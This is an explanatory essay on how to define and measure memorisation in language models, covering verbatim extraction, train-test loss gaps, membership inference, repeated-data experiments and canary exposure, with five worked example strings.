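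Models rarely reproduced strings that had only a few copies in the training data. Beyond that, each doubling of the number of copies, up to about 900, added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of strings reproduced. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points. The largest model completed 33% of the test strings when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450, so a failure with a short prompt is weak evidence that the weights don't hold the string.

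The rise in word-for-word reproduction with the number of copies doesn't by itself show whether a model is storing text or learning what is common. Either could explain why a model recites the verse from Genesis, because extra copies are also evidence of how the prefix normally continues. An ideal statistician who had seen a 50-token prefix once couldn't tell whether other continuations were common, but after seeing it 800 times, always with the same continuation, would be almost certain that they weren't.

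The comparison also mixes different kinds of text. Strings with hundreds of copies are often licences and page templates, which may be easier to predict than ordinary prose even without repetition. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the number of copies themselves. Lee and colleagues did so by removing duplicates, and copied output fell about tenfold. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) varies the frequency of sensitive data over six levels during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset.

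*Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) held the training data fixed and varied how strongly training rewards confident predictions. It added a second loss, calculated from exaggerated probabilities, to the ordinary one and increased its weight from one model to the next. Under ordinary training, the total surprisal (negative log probability) of a suffix was about 4.4 points lower for frequent strings than for rare ones. When the second loss had a weight of 0.8, surprisal was lower for both groups, but rare strings still scored 29.7 and frequent ones 27.2. Strings that occurred only once also improved. If the scores are in natural logarithms, 27.2 corresponds to a probability of about 1.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, so frequency affected predictions even for strings that the model would almost never reproduce.

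Text does not have to repeat in the training data for a model to recite it, either. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched complete training corpora for the text that three open models produced. Without a prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3 32B's outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from its training data. The researchers inspected the longest matches and found mostly coding exercises and code. A smaller model, Comma, mostly reproduced licences, code and templated pages, but 6.6% of its unprompted outputs contained a long run that occurred only once in its corpus. Some of those runs may have had near-duplicates, as a rental agreement would, that an exact search would miss.

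In the same study, the models were given the first 50 tokens of a random training document and produced the true next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases. But 9.0% to 13.6% of their outputs contained a long run of text from somewhere in the corpus, usually from a different document. The standard test counts such an output as a failure even though the model has copied a passage.

### What a long match rules out

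A match has to be long to be evidence of memorisation. The usual reason, given by Cooper (2026) in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, is that each extra word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued, so the chance of a coincidental match falls steeply. Researchers normally require at least 50 tokens, about 37 words of English. In the Pile, which includes program code, 50 tokens averaged only 25 words.

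Cooper and colleagues tested how the length of the target text affects extraction from OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the period its training data covered and 5,000 from entries dated after it, and gave the model 50 tokens of each. The model produced the exact next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so ordinary predictability could explain roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction. It produced the exact next 50 tokens for 0.74% of the training passages and for one of the 5,000 later passages, which was found to contain text from the training data.

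If a run of 10 tokens matches with probability 0.018, five such runs in a row should match with probability 0.018<sup>5</sup>, or about two in a billion. This assumes that every run is about as hard to predict as the average one and that matching one run doesn't make matching the next more likely. Both assumptions are reasonable for most prose. Human writing shows a similar pattern. Barmina and colleagues tested sentences they had confirmed were absent from a training corpus, and found that these still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, but never more than 49.

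Cooper wrote the critique in September 2026 because people preparing copyright lawsuits wanted to cite *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper by Liu and colleagues. Liu's team fine-tuned commercial models and gave them detailed plot summaries of short excerpts from books. The team generated 100 passages for each excerpt and counted a word in the book as covered if it was part of any matching run of at least five words. By this measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

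By the collision formula from the previous section, a five-word match is weak evidence of memorisation. For a book of 75,000 words, the procedure generates about 7.5 million words, which gives 5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> pairs of positions to compare. Five words are about 6.7 tokens. At 3 bits of collision entropy per token, the expected number of chance matches is over half a million, or about seven for each word in the book, although they would cluster on common phrases. At 5 bits per token, it is about fifty for the whole book. Chance matches could therefore account for almost all of the coverage or almost none of it, depending on the collision entropy, which nobody measured. For 50-token matches, the expected number is far below one at either entropy.

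The summaries make matches even more likely because they supply names, events and distinctive words in the right order. Liu and colleagues removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model can rebuild a sentence from words scattered through a summary. Cooper also criticises them for not running the procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how much coverage is possible without memorisation. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, a model fine-tuned on synthetic stories still covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, are real extraction, so the critique undermines the coverage figures but not the finding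 that fine-tuning can lead a model to output memorised text.

### Long strings that are common or predictable

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes Carlini's argument that when a "sufficiently large and unique" piece of training data comes out of a model, the model must have stored it somewhere. Uniqueness matters as much as size. A fifty-token match with Genesis is too long to be a lucky guess, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on one document or ten thousand.

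A string can also be long and easy to predict. Given the same prompts as GPT-Neo, GPT-2, a family of similar models trained on different web text, completed about 6% of the strings, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The strings GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Its training text may have included some of the common phrases, so the 6% probably combines strings that any competent model can predict from the prompt with strings that are common across the web. Llama 3.1 70B provides a clearer case. In an informal check, Cooper and colleagues found that it readily continued a nonsense phrase about a green pizza telescope once the prompt had repeated it. The model could continue the repetition for thousands of tokens without having been trained on the phrase.

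A string's length is only a proxy for how unpredictable it is. Fifty tokens of original prose at 3 bits each carry 150 bits of information, while fifty tokens of a number list may carry almost none after the first few tokens.

### Probability and copying in law

Lemley and Cooper describe memorisation as a property of the model's probabilities, which extraction merely reveals. In their account, a model has memorised a training sequence when training has led it to give that sequence unusually high probability, so that one continuation is much more likely than the plausible alternatives.

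Their clearest example is *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given a short snippet from the opening, Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2% match to the original on simple measures of similarity. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although it was also in the training data, and the model wrote a different story with some of the same characters. The model gave the original text of *Harry Potter* high enough probabilities to reproduce it, but for *Sandman Slim* it spread the probabilities over many plausible continuations.

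Extraction can show that a model's weights encode a book, but not which document supplied it. In the *Harry Potter* result, the researchers' copy came from Books3, a collection of pirated books in Llama's training data, and used British spelling. The model wrote the American version, so it had probably learned from other copies as well.

For copyright, this uncertainty often doesn't matter. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it without much difficulty. This test is close to the definition with a limited number of attempts, and it doesn't depend on the number of copies in the training data. But separating memorisation from generalisation requires a standard of comparison for "unusually high", because the next number in a list and the end of a famous verse both have a very high probability.

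### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth and colleagues sorted reproduced strings according to why a model might be able to produce them. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. They counted a string as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

| Category | Rule | Typical text |
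|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least 6 copies in the training data | Licences, liturgy, web page boilerplate |
| Reconstruction | Repeats a short unit or follows a regular number sequence | "Go Go Go", chapter indexes |
| Recollection | Neither of these | Legal and liturgical texts with small variations |

The threshold of six copies comes from the largest model. For strings with few copies, its loss was a good guide to which ones it had memorised. The difference in loss between memorised and other strings was greatest at six copies and nearly vanished for highly duplicated text. The team tested other small thresholds, and none did better. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses the same boundary, calling memorised strings with up to five copies "recollected" and those with more "recited".

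Recitation made up most of the memorised text in every model. Recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.49% of memorised strings in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. Reconstruction barely increased, which suggests that even small models had learned to count and repeat. During the training of the largest model, recitation's share fell as recollection's rose, so repeated exposure to the same popular strings cannot explain all the accumulated memorisation. Reconstruction jumped about 86% of the way through training, and the researchers conjecture that the model had learned to handle more complex templates.

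To test whether the categories were useful, the team tried to predict which strings a model would memorise. They fitted a separate logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to each category, then compared these with a single regression for all strings and with three regressions based on categories that a computer search had selected. The hand-made categories gave more accurate and better calibrated predictions, except for recollection, where many strings predicted to be memorised were not.

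The factors behind memorisation also differed between the three kinds. Rare tokens made recollection less likely. An unpredictable prompt made recitation and recollection more likely, perhaps because an unusual opening points to one particular continuation, but it had no such effect on reconstruction. Extra copies made memorisation more likely for strings below the threshold but hardly affected those above it.

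That last result seems to contradict the steady rise up to 900 copies in GPT-Neo. This may be because the Pythia regressions already included the model's loss on the continuation. If extra copies work by lowering that loss, they will appear to add little once the regression accounts for it. Including the loss also makes the predictive test less impressive, since a model is unlikely to reproduce a continuation word for word when its loss on that continuation is high.

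The taxonomy settles part of the problem by picking out strings that a model could produce from a rule and by separating widely copied text from the rare text that matters most for privacy. But its rules use only the string and the corpus, so they cannot show how the model produced its output. A model may have stored a number list that the taxonomy classes as reconstruction, or assembled a legal clause classed as recollection from many similar ones. For the famous verse, the taxonomy mostly restates the question, because "recitation" means that the model reproduced a string with many copies, and the dispute was about whether doing so is memorisation or a correct estimate of what is common. The cutoff at six copies is also arbitrary. If five more websites repost a private phone number, it moves from recollection to recitation but is no less private.

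### The five test strings

The opening of Genesis is extractable from any model that can continue it correctly. Its first verse is only ten words long, so the model would have to continue to about the start of the third verse to meet the 50-token standard. The watch spam is also extractable if the model reproduces it to the same standard, and both strings count equally as recitation under this test. This fits Olah's use of "memorisation" for the ability to produce long verbatim quotes.

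The private phone number is the clearest case of memorisation, but the test may well miss it because models rarely reproduce strings they have seen only once. Suppose a model gives each of the ten correct digits a probability of 0.4, but gives a wrong digit a higher probability at one position, so greedy decoding fails. The full number still has a probability of 0.4<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 9,500, which is roughly a million times better than a blind guess. Even if the model produced the number, the 50-token standard would exclude it for being too short, although a model is far less likely to match a phone number by chance than a long stretch of counting.

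The list of numbers from 1 to 1000 easily meets the length standard. If the list is in the training data and the model continues it correctly, the list is extractable, whether the model used a stored copy or added one each time. The training data probably also contains more than six copies, so the list satisfies the rules for both recitation and reconstruction, and its label depends on which rule is applied first.

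For the rental agreement, moving the end of the prefix by a few lines can change both whether the model reproduces the next 50 tokens and whether that counts as recitation or recollection. If those tokens are a standard clause, the model can have learned them from thousands of other agreements, and reproducing them is recitation. If they include the tenant's name and address, only this page supplied that information, so a correct answer would be recollection.

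## Comparing loss on training text and on held-out text

A recitation test does not distinguish the famous verse from the spam, and it often misses the phone number. The commenter's second proposal in the January 2023 exchange was to count as memorised whatever makes loss significantly lower on the training set than on a test set from the same distribution.

A pattern in the underlying distribution appears about as often in held-out documents as in training documents, so learning it improves a model's predictions on both. If learning a pattern lowers training loss but not held-out loss, the pattern must therefore be peculiar to the training sample.

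### Gaps for a corpus, a document and a string

For a whole corpus, the train-test loss gap is

$$G = L_{\text{test}} - L_{\text{train}}$$

where each *L* is an average in bits per token. A single document lies on only one side of the split, so a researcher has to compare it with similar documents from the other side:

$$G(d) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(d'_i) - L(d)$$

Here *d* is a training document and *d′*<sub>1</sub> to *d′*<sub>m</sub> are held-out documents of the same kind. The comparison is only as reliable as the match between *d* and the held-out documents, because documents differ greatly in how hard they are to predict.

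For a substring *s*, the natural quantity is the total surprise at its own tokens. If *C*<sub>train</sub>(*s*) is the average total over its occurrences in training documents, and *C*<sub>test</sub>(*s*) the average over its occurrences in held-out ones, then

$$G(s) = C_{\text{test}}(s) - C_{\text{train}}(s)$$

A string that never occurs in the held-out text needs a stand-in, such as another phone number.

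Suppose the opening of Genesis appears in 1 of every 10,000 documents. A training set of a million documents will contain it about 100 times, and a test set of 10,000 about once. Say the passage has 50 tokens and a total loss of 150 bits under a model that hasn't been trained on it. After training on 100 copies, the loss might be 10 bits, nearly all of it on the first few words, so a model given those words can reproduce the rest. The loss is the same 10 bits on the held-out copy, so there is no gap between training and held-out loss. A ten-digit number in one training document has a loss of about 33 bits before the model learns it and perhaps 2 bits afterwards. A different ten-digit number in a held-out document still has a loss of about 33 bits, which leaves a gap of about 31 bits.

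| | Verse, 100 training copies | Number, 1 training copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in training text | 10 bits | 2 bits |
| Cost in held-out text | 10 bits | 33 bits (another number) |
| Gap on the string | 0 | 31 bits |
| Gap averaged over a 500-token document | 0 | 0.06 bits per token |
| Gap averaged over the training set | 0 | 0.00000006 bits per token |

Memorising one phone number changes the gap between average training and test loss too little to detect. If the average loss of a document varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per token, the test loss from 10,000 documents has a standard error of 0.005 bits per token, about 80,000 times the phone number's contribution to the gap. The same gap could also have different causes. A gap of 0.01 bits per token over this training set totals five million bits, which might come from 160,000 memorised phone numbers or from a slightly lower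 loss on every page.

A random test set of this size also has a 37% chance of containing no copy of the verse, in which case there is no held-out loss on it to compare with the training loss.

### Removing duplicates changes the verdict

The verse's gap is zero only because the verse is also in the test set. Suppose a researcher cleans the test set by deleting every document that shares a run of 50 tokens with the training set. This removes the verse, so it is compared instead with fresh passages of the same length, on which the model's loss is about 150 bits. The gap is now 140 bits and the verse counts as memorised, although the model hasn't changed.

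Removing repeats before training also changes the model. If a developer keeps one copy of each repeated passage and then splits the documents at random, a repeated verse ends up in either the training set or the held-out set, but not both. The model sees it at most once and probably can't recite it.

Researchers clean test sets to avoid contamination, which is the presence of test material in the training data. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that even one copy of a test set in the training data can push the measured loss below the lowest that uncontaminated models can reach. Contamination lowers test loss towards training loss, so it hides memorisation. Cleaning is clearly right for an exam-style benchmark, which tests how a model handles new questions, but less clearly right for the verse, because a random sample of the web would contain it.

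The effect of removing near-duplicates of training text from the held-out set may be large compared with the gap between training and held-out loss. In C4, 4.6% of validation examples have a near-duplicate in the training set. If a model predicts those examples 1.2 bits per token better than the rest, as Transformer-XL did on LM1B, deleting them raises the average validation loss by about 0.055 bits per token.

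The choice of test set can change which of two models scores better. Lee and colleagues trained their larger model on the original C4 and on a version with repeated substrings removed. Removing the repeats made the model worse on validation pages that had duplicates in the original training set, but improved its perplexity (2 raised to the power of the loss in bits) on Wikipedia by almost 3 points.

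### Membership inference

Membership inference uses this gap to judge whether a model was trained on a given document. The simplest method classifies a document as training text if its loss is below a threshold. Researchers often summarise a method's performance by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training document above a random held-out one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

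Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five membership inference methods on Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile. On the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the loss test had an AUC of 0.513 over the whole Pile. The best method, which subtracts a second model's loss to adjust for how hard the text is to predict, reached 0.558.

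One likely reason is that held-out documents share so much wording with the training set. The researchers counted how many of the seven-word runs in each held-out document also occurred in the training set. They repeated the loss test using only held-out documents with an overlap of 20% or less.

| Source | Average seven-word overlap | AUC, all held-out documents | AUC, low-overlap documents only |
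|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% | 0.516 | 0.666 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 39.3% | 0.527 | 0.787 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 41.0% | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| GitHub (program code) | 76.9% | 0.678 | 0.878 |

The model and its training data are the same in both AUC columns. Duan and colleagues warn against building benchmarks with this kind of filter, because it picks out the held-out documents least like the training set. A high AUC may then show only that those documents are unusual. Overlap can't fully explain the poor results, since GitHub has the most overlap and the highest AUC. A seven-word match is also only about nine tokens long, so many of the matches could be coincidences.

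### When the two sides differ

Some benchmarks avoid overlap by using older pages as training texts and newer pages as held-out texts. Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards shared only 13.9% of their seven-word runs with Pythia's training data, and the best AUC on the largest model rose to 0.796. But language and subject matter change over time, so a method may be detecting a document's age. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that used only the words in each document, not the model. On a popular benchmark of this kind, it identified 94.7% of the training documents while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, far better than any method that used the model.

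Careless deduplication can also make the training and held-out sets differ. Suppose an engineer holds out 1% of documents at random, removes repeats within the training set, and then deletes held-out documents that match a training document. A unique document has a 1% chance of being in the held-out set. A text with two copies remains there only if both copies were held out, which has a probability of 0.01%. It therefore contributes 0.0002 documents to the held-out set on average, a fiftieth of what a unique text contributes. *CheckMIABench* proposes deduplicating the whole corpus before splitting it.

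For models that already exist, the same researchers used a version saved partway through training. If the documents come in random order, those used before the save are that version's training texts, and those used later are a fair held-out sample. On such a split of the Pile, word-based classifiers did no better than chance, and none of six published methods beat chance significantly on models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

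Even a random split doesn't make documents independent. News sites publish reworded versions of the same agency report, and a split may put one version in training and another in the test set. To study this, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*) fine-tuned a Pythia model 128 times on news articles, randomly including or excluding the target articles each time. This let them use LiRA, a strong method that compares a document's loss with its typical losses in models that did and didn't train on it.

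They set the threshold to allow 1% false positives when no version of an article was in training. When other versions were in training but the article itself was not, LiRA wrongly labelled it a training document 99.7% of the time. Removing articles that were at least 80% similar and retraining didn't solve the problem. Among articles whose remaining versions were 50% to 70% similar, 92% were still false positives at a threshold meant to allow 5%. With paraphrases that shared almost no wording, the rate was only 10%, so the false positives came mainly from shared wording, not shared facts.

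Duan and colleagues had found the opposite for artificial near-duplicates. When they replaced a few tokens of a training text with random ones, the methods classified the result as unseen with high confidence. Random tokens raise the loss because they are hard to predict in any text, whereas a reworded news report is still ordinary prose.

The news experiment used fine-tuning, which leaves a stronger trace than ordinary training, but it still shows that the gap is ambiguous. A low loss on a document may come from training on that document or on related ones, and only the first is memorisation of that document. The two effects can be partly separated. When the training data always included other versions of an article, the loss still gave some indication of whether the exact article was included too, with an AUC of 0.75.

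### The gap left by one document

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in a randomised experiment. They paired new documents of the same source, length and difficulty, and chose one of each pair at random. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, in the original order but with the chosen documents inserted. Their baseline was the official model, which was trained without the inserted documents.

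The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which neither document had appeared in the earlier training data. Inserting a document once lowered its loss by 0.0221 nats (about 0.032 bits) per token more than its partner's. That is less than the 0.055 bits that cleaning the test set might add. Over a paper of 4,096 tokens, the difference totals about 130 bits, roughly the information in four phone numbers, spread across the whole text.

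The inserted document improved more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real, but it varies too much to identify individual documents reliably. The AUC was 0.767 with the official model as a baseline and 0.519 with loss alone. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test with the baseline caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. At that threshold, if one candidate in 500 were a training document, more than 99% of those flagged would be false alarms. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues had already argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that such tests work on language models only when they combine results from many documents. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection.

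The model also improved on documents it never saw. Training on other arXiv papers lowered its loss on held-out arXiv papers by 0.0421 nats per token, while inserting a paper into the training data lowered the loss on that paper by only another 0.0232. By the loss definition, the first reduction is generalisation and the second is memorisation, so the model learned more about arXiv papers in general than about the particular ones it saw.

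A document can have a detectable gap even if the model can't recite it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion weights, each on a random half of a set of C4 pages. For models trained once on the amount of data usually recommended for their size, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7. Of the 1,000 pages LiRA flagged most confidently in one model, 713 were training pages. Even for the most easily extracted of these, someone would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens word for word. The opposite is true of the verse, which the model can recite even though it has no gap.

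### Why a single pass leaves little behind

Developers usually train a large model only once on most of its corpus. The first time training reaches a document, it computes the loss before adjusting the weights to fit that document, so the result is in effect a test loss. The average loss recorded during a single pass is therefore about what fresh documents would have given at the same stages of training. A gap between training and held-out loss appears only if someone measures the training documents again afterwards, and it consists of whatever remains of each document's single update after all the later ones.

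Much of that trace fades as training continues. In the OLMo experiment, the model ended training with at most 21% of the peak gain on documents inserted during the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 updates. Later documents reinforce what the model has learned about a common verse but not about a phone number.

Training several times on the same data widens the gap. Hayes and colleagues trained a small model for one pass on a full dataset and, in a separate run, for two passes on half of it, so that both runs used the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two. Under more extreme repetition, test loss itself gets worse. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a model trained for 100 passes on a small corpus, whose validation loss reached its minimum at pass 16 and rose after that. *Prescriptive Scaling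 Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) models the harm from repetition as a penalty that is zero for one pass and grows faster than linearly with the number of repeats. Developers who make only one pass can also drop some of the usual safeguards against overfitting. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, only hurts performance in that case.

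But in one pass over a corpus, a model trains 100 times on a passage that has 100 copies. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times and found that the gap grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, reaching about 1 bit per token. They could see this growth because the held-out papers had no copies in training. If the same papers had been in both sets, as the verse is, there would have been no gap to measure.

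### Anthropic's repeated-data experiment

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when a small part of a corpus repeats many times. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from repeating a small subset, such as 1% of the total repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times. The test set contained none of the repeated text.

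Repeating data a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny subset a very large number of times. An intermediate number of repeats did the most harm. When 0.1% of the data occurred 100 times, a model with 800 million weights had a test loss almost as high as that of a normal model with 340 million. Test loss rose midway through training, before falling again, only when repeats made up 90% of the tokens. At 50% the rise became a long plateau, and at 10% the harm was a higher loss at the end.

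The researchers explain the damage with some rough arithmetic. An 800-million-weight model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, a model half the size about 2.2, and a model that has fully memorised a text about 0. If memorising the repeated tenth costs the larger model half its effective size, its average training loss is

$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though predictions on everything else get worse.

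The same sum gives the loss on a test set that includes the repeated passages in the same proportion as the training set. On that test set, the memorising model does slightly better than the ordinary one and has no gap between training and test loss. On Anthropic's test set, which leaves out the repeats, it does clearly worse and has a gap of 0.22 nats, or about 0.32 bits, per token. Under the loss definition, we therefore can't tell whether this model has memorised anything until we decide whether the repeated passages belong to the distribution, which is the problem Olah's spam example raised.

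The answer matters because memorisation damaged a general skill in this experiment. When repeats made up 3% of training, the worst-affected models performed on ordinary text like normal models at most 15% smaller. But when continuing a paragraph that already appeared several times in the prompt, they did only as well as normal models a third of their size.

### Verdicts on the five strings

With an ordinary random split, the famous verse has almost no gap between training and held-out loss, so it counts as generalisation under the definition, as the commenter wanted, even if the model recites it perfectly.

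The garbled wedding spam in C4 also occurs at the same rate in both sets, about 0.02% of training and validation documents, so a model that has learned it predicts it equally well in both. A different split could distinguish the spam from the verse. If the test pages came from other websites or a later crawl, they would still include the verse but might not include the spam, because its operator may use only certain sites or may have stopped. Only the spam would then have a large gap. That matches the intuition that only the spam is junk, but the two sets would no longer come from one distribution, as the comparison requires.

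A model that has learned the phone number has an unmistakable gap of 31 bits on the ten digits, but averaging over the page hides the gap, so a researcher has to know where to look. A single exposure is unlikely to teach a model the number so well. If the loss on each digit fell by only the average 0.032 bits, the total loss on the number would still be almost 33 bits. The loss on unpredictable tokens probably falls by more than average, but a fall to 2 bits for the whole number would be exceptional.

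The numbers from 1 to 1000 show no gap between training and held-out loss, since a model that can count predicts held-out lists just as well. A stored copy of a common list would produce the same result, so we can't tell from the gap whether the model counted or used a copy. A list that starts at 48,213 would be more informative because it is unlikely to occur anywhere in training, so low loss on it would mean that the model can count without a stored copy.

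Each part of the rental agreement needs to be judged separately. The standard clauses show no gap between training and held-out loss because thousands of held-out agreements contain them too, but the tenant's name and address can show one. A single score for the page combines both parts, and the news experiment suggests that using it could lead us to classify the page as a training document when the model had seen only other agreements from the same template.

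## Rarity in the data distribution

The gap between training and held-out loss is hard to measure for a single string, because a string that occurs only in training has no held-out copy to compare it with. The commenter's first proposal in the January 2023 exchange depends on how rare the string is in the data distribution, so it doesn't need a held-out copy.

### Three conditions

Let *q*(*s*) be the probability that a document freshly drawn from the data distribution contains the string *s*. A model has memorised *s* if:

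1. the model predicts *s* well, for instance by giving the whole string a probability of at least one half after the text that precedes it;
2. at least one training document contains *s*; and
3. *q*(*s*) is negligible.

The commenter left the first condition unstated, but without it the definition would describe the training data and not the model.

A natural reading of "negligible" is that the expected number of documents containing *s* is far below one. In a sample of *n* documents, that number is *n* × *q*(*s*), so whether a probability is negligible depends on the size of the corpus. A string with a probability of one in a billion has an expected count of 0.001 in a million documents, but 10 in ten billion.

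Rarity also depends on where the string ends, since adding tokens can only make a string rarer. The opening of Genesis is common, but the same words followed by the first sentence of one preacher's sermon probably occur in only one document. Almost any original passage of a few dozen tokens meets the third condition, so for long strings most cases depend on the first condition.

### Counting documents

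Nobody can look up *q*(*s*) for web text, so Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used a count instead in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. In their terms, a model has *k*-eidetically memorised a string if someone can extract the string from the model and at most *k* training documents contain it. The name comes from eidetic memory, the ability to recall something after seeing it once. A smaller *k* means a stronger and usually more worrying form of memorisation.

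The researchers generated 600,000 texts from GPT-2, ranked them by several signs of memorisation and checked 1,800 candidates with the help of the model's creators. They found 604 that matched the training data word for word. Of these, 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Another match contained a random 128-bit identifier that occurred in one training document, although a web search found it in three documents.

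A string with *k* = 1 may still have occurred many times in training, because *k* counts documents and not occurrences. The researchers list nine random-looking strings that GPT-2 had memorised from one document each. The least repeated of them occurred 10 times in its document, and so about 120 times in training, because GPT-2 went through the data about 12 times. Another occurred 311 times in its document. In a separate test, the researchers used a single page of Reddit links, some of them repeated. Given the start of a link, the largest GPT-2 model produced every link that occurred at least 33 times on the page, or about 400 times in training, while the smallest model produced none.

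Counting documents suits the rarity definition, since *q*(*s*) is also a probability per document. But it makes *k* = 1 poor evidence that a model can store a string after one exposure. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a stricter test set, in which every 100-token sequence appears only once in the training data.

### Planting strings with a known probability

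Researchers who generate a string at random don't have to estimate its probability. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) inserted such strings, called canaries, into training data. They defined unintended memorisation as a model revealing training data that is irrelevant to its task and can't help its accuracy. A random number meets that description by construction.

A canary has a fixed part and a random part, as in "The random number is 281265017". After training, the researchers rank the true canary among all the strings they could have inserted, from the most to the least probable under the model. If *R* is the set of possible strings, then

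$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

Nine random digits can form a billion strings, so the maximum exposure is log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits. In one experiment, the true canary ranked first, with a total surprise of 14.63 bits against 18.56 for the runner-up, which means the model gave it about 15 times the runner-up's probability. Most of the other leading candidates differed from the canary by only a digit or two.

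Exposure also measures how unlikely a canary's rank would be by chance. If the model has learned nothing about a canary, every rank is equally likely, so the probability of an exposure of at least *e* bits is about 2<sup>−*e*</sup>. An exposure of 10 or more would occur by chance in about one in a thousand canaries. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) gives about 1 as the typical exposure without memorisation.

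High exposure doesn't mean the model will produce the canary. In the nine-digit example, the model's most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure, but therefore tests separately whether the model generates the planted code. It also points out that exposure depends on the set of candidates. A canary chosen from 1,000 possibilities can't score above 10 bits, even if the model outputs it every time.

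Experiments with canaries showed that a model can memorise a rare string without overfitting. When Carlini and colleagues trained a small model repeatedly on a sample of news text, exposure peaked at about the tenth pass, when test loss reached its minimum. The model was memorising the random number while its predictions on new text were still improving. Memorisation also depends heavily on the amount of other data. For Smart Compose, Google's email-completion system, the team inserted canaries into a training set of billions of word sequences. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10.

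Exposure avoids the problem of unknown frequency only for planted strings (canaries). The opening of Genesis has no obvious set of alternatives to rank it against. A researcher could rank a real phone number against all other ten-digit numbers, but that assumes the number is as arbitrary as a canary, and a company's switchboard number may appear on a thousand pages.

### The frequency of a string seen once

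Suppose a string occurs in exactly one of a million training documents. Its true rate might be one in a million or one in a trillion. The probability of exactly one occurrence is about 37% at the higher rate and about one in a million at the lower rate.

This would nearly settle the matter in favour of the higher rate if the string had been chosen before anyone looked at the sample, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 per million. But researchers usually choose a string because it appeared in the sample, and there may be so many strings with a rate of one in a trillion that some of them are bound to appear.

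Suppose that every document contains exactly one string. Half a million strings each appear at a rate of one in a million documents, and 500 billion each appear at a rate of one in a trillion, so each group accounts for half of all documents. In a sample of a million documents, about 184,000 strings from the more common group will occur exactly once, and so will about 500,000 from the rarer group. A string seen once therefore has a 73% chance of being from the rarer group. If that group accounted for only 1% of documents, the chance would drop to about 3%, even though the string would still have been seen exactly once.

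Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, recovers part of the missing information. Let *N*<sub>1</sub> be the number of strings seen exactly once and *N*<sub>2</sub> the number seen exactly twice. The total probability of all the strings that the sample missed is then roughly

$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

If we set aside one document at random, its string will be missing from the rest of the sample only if it occurs once in the whole sample, which has probability *N*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. The document we set aside is equivalent to a fresh draw, so the next document should contain a new string with about the same probability. In the example, *N*<sub>1</sub> is about 684,000, so the estimate is 68%, which is correct.

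The same method gives the average true rate of the strings seen once:

$$\frac{2N_2}{n\,N_1}$$

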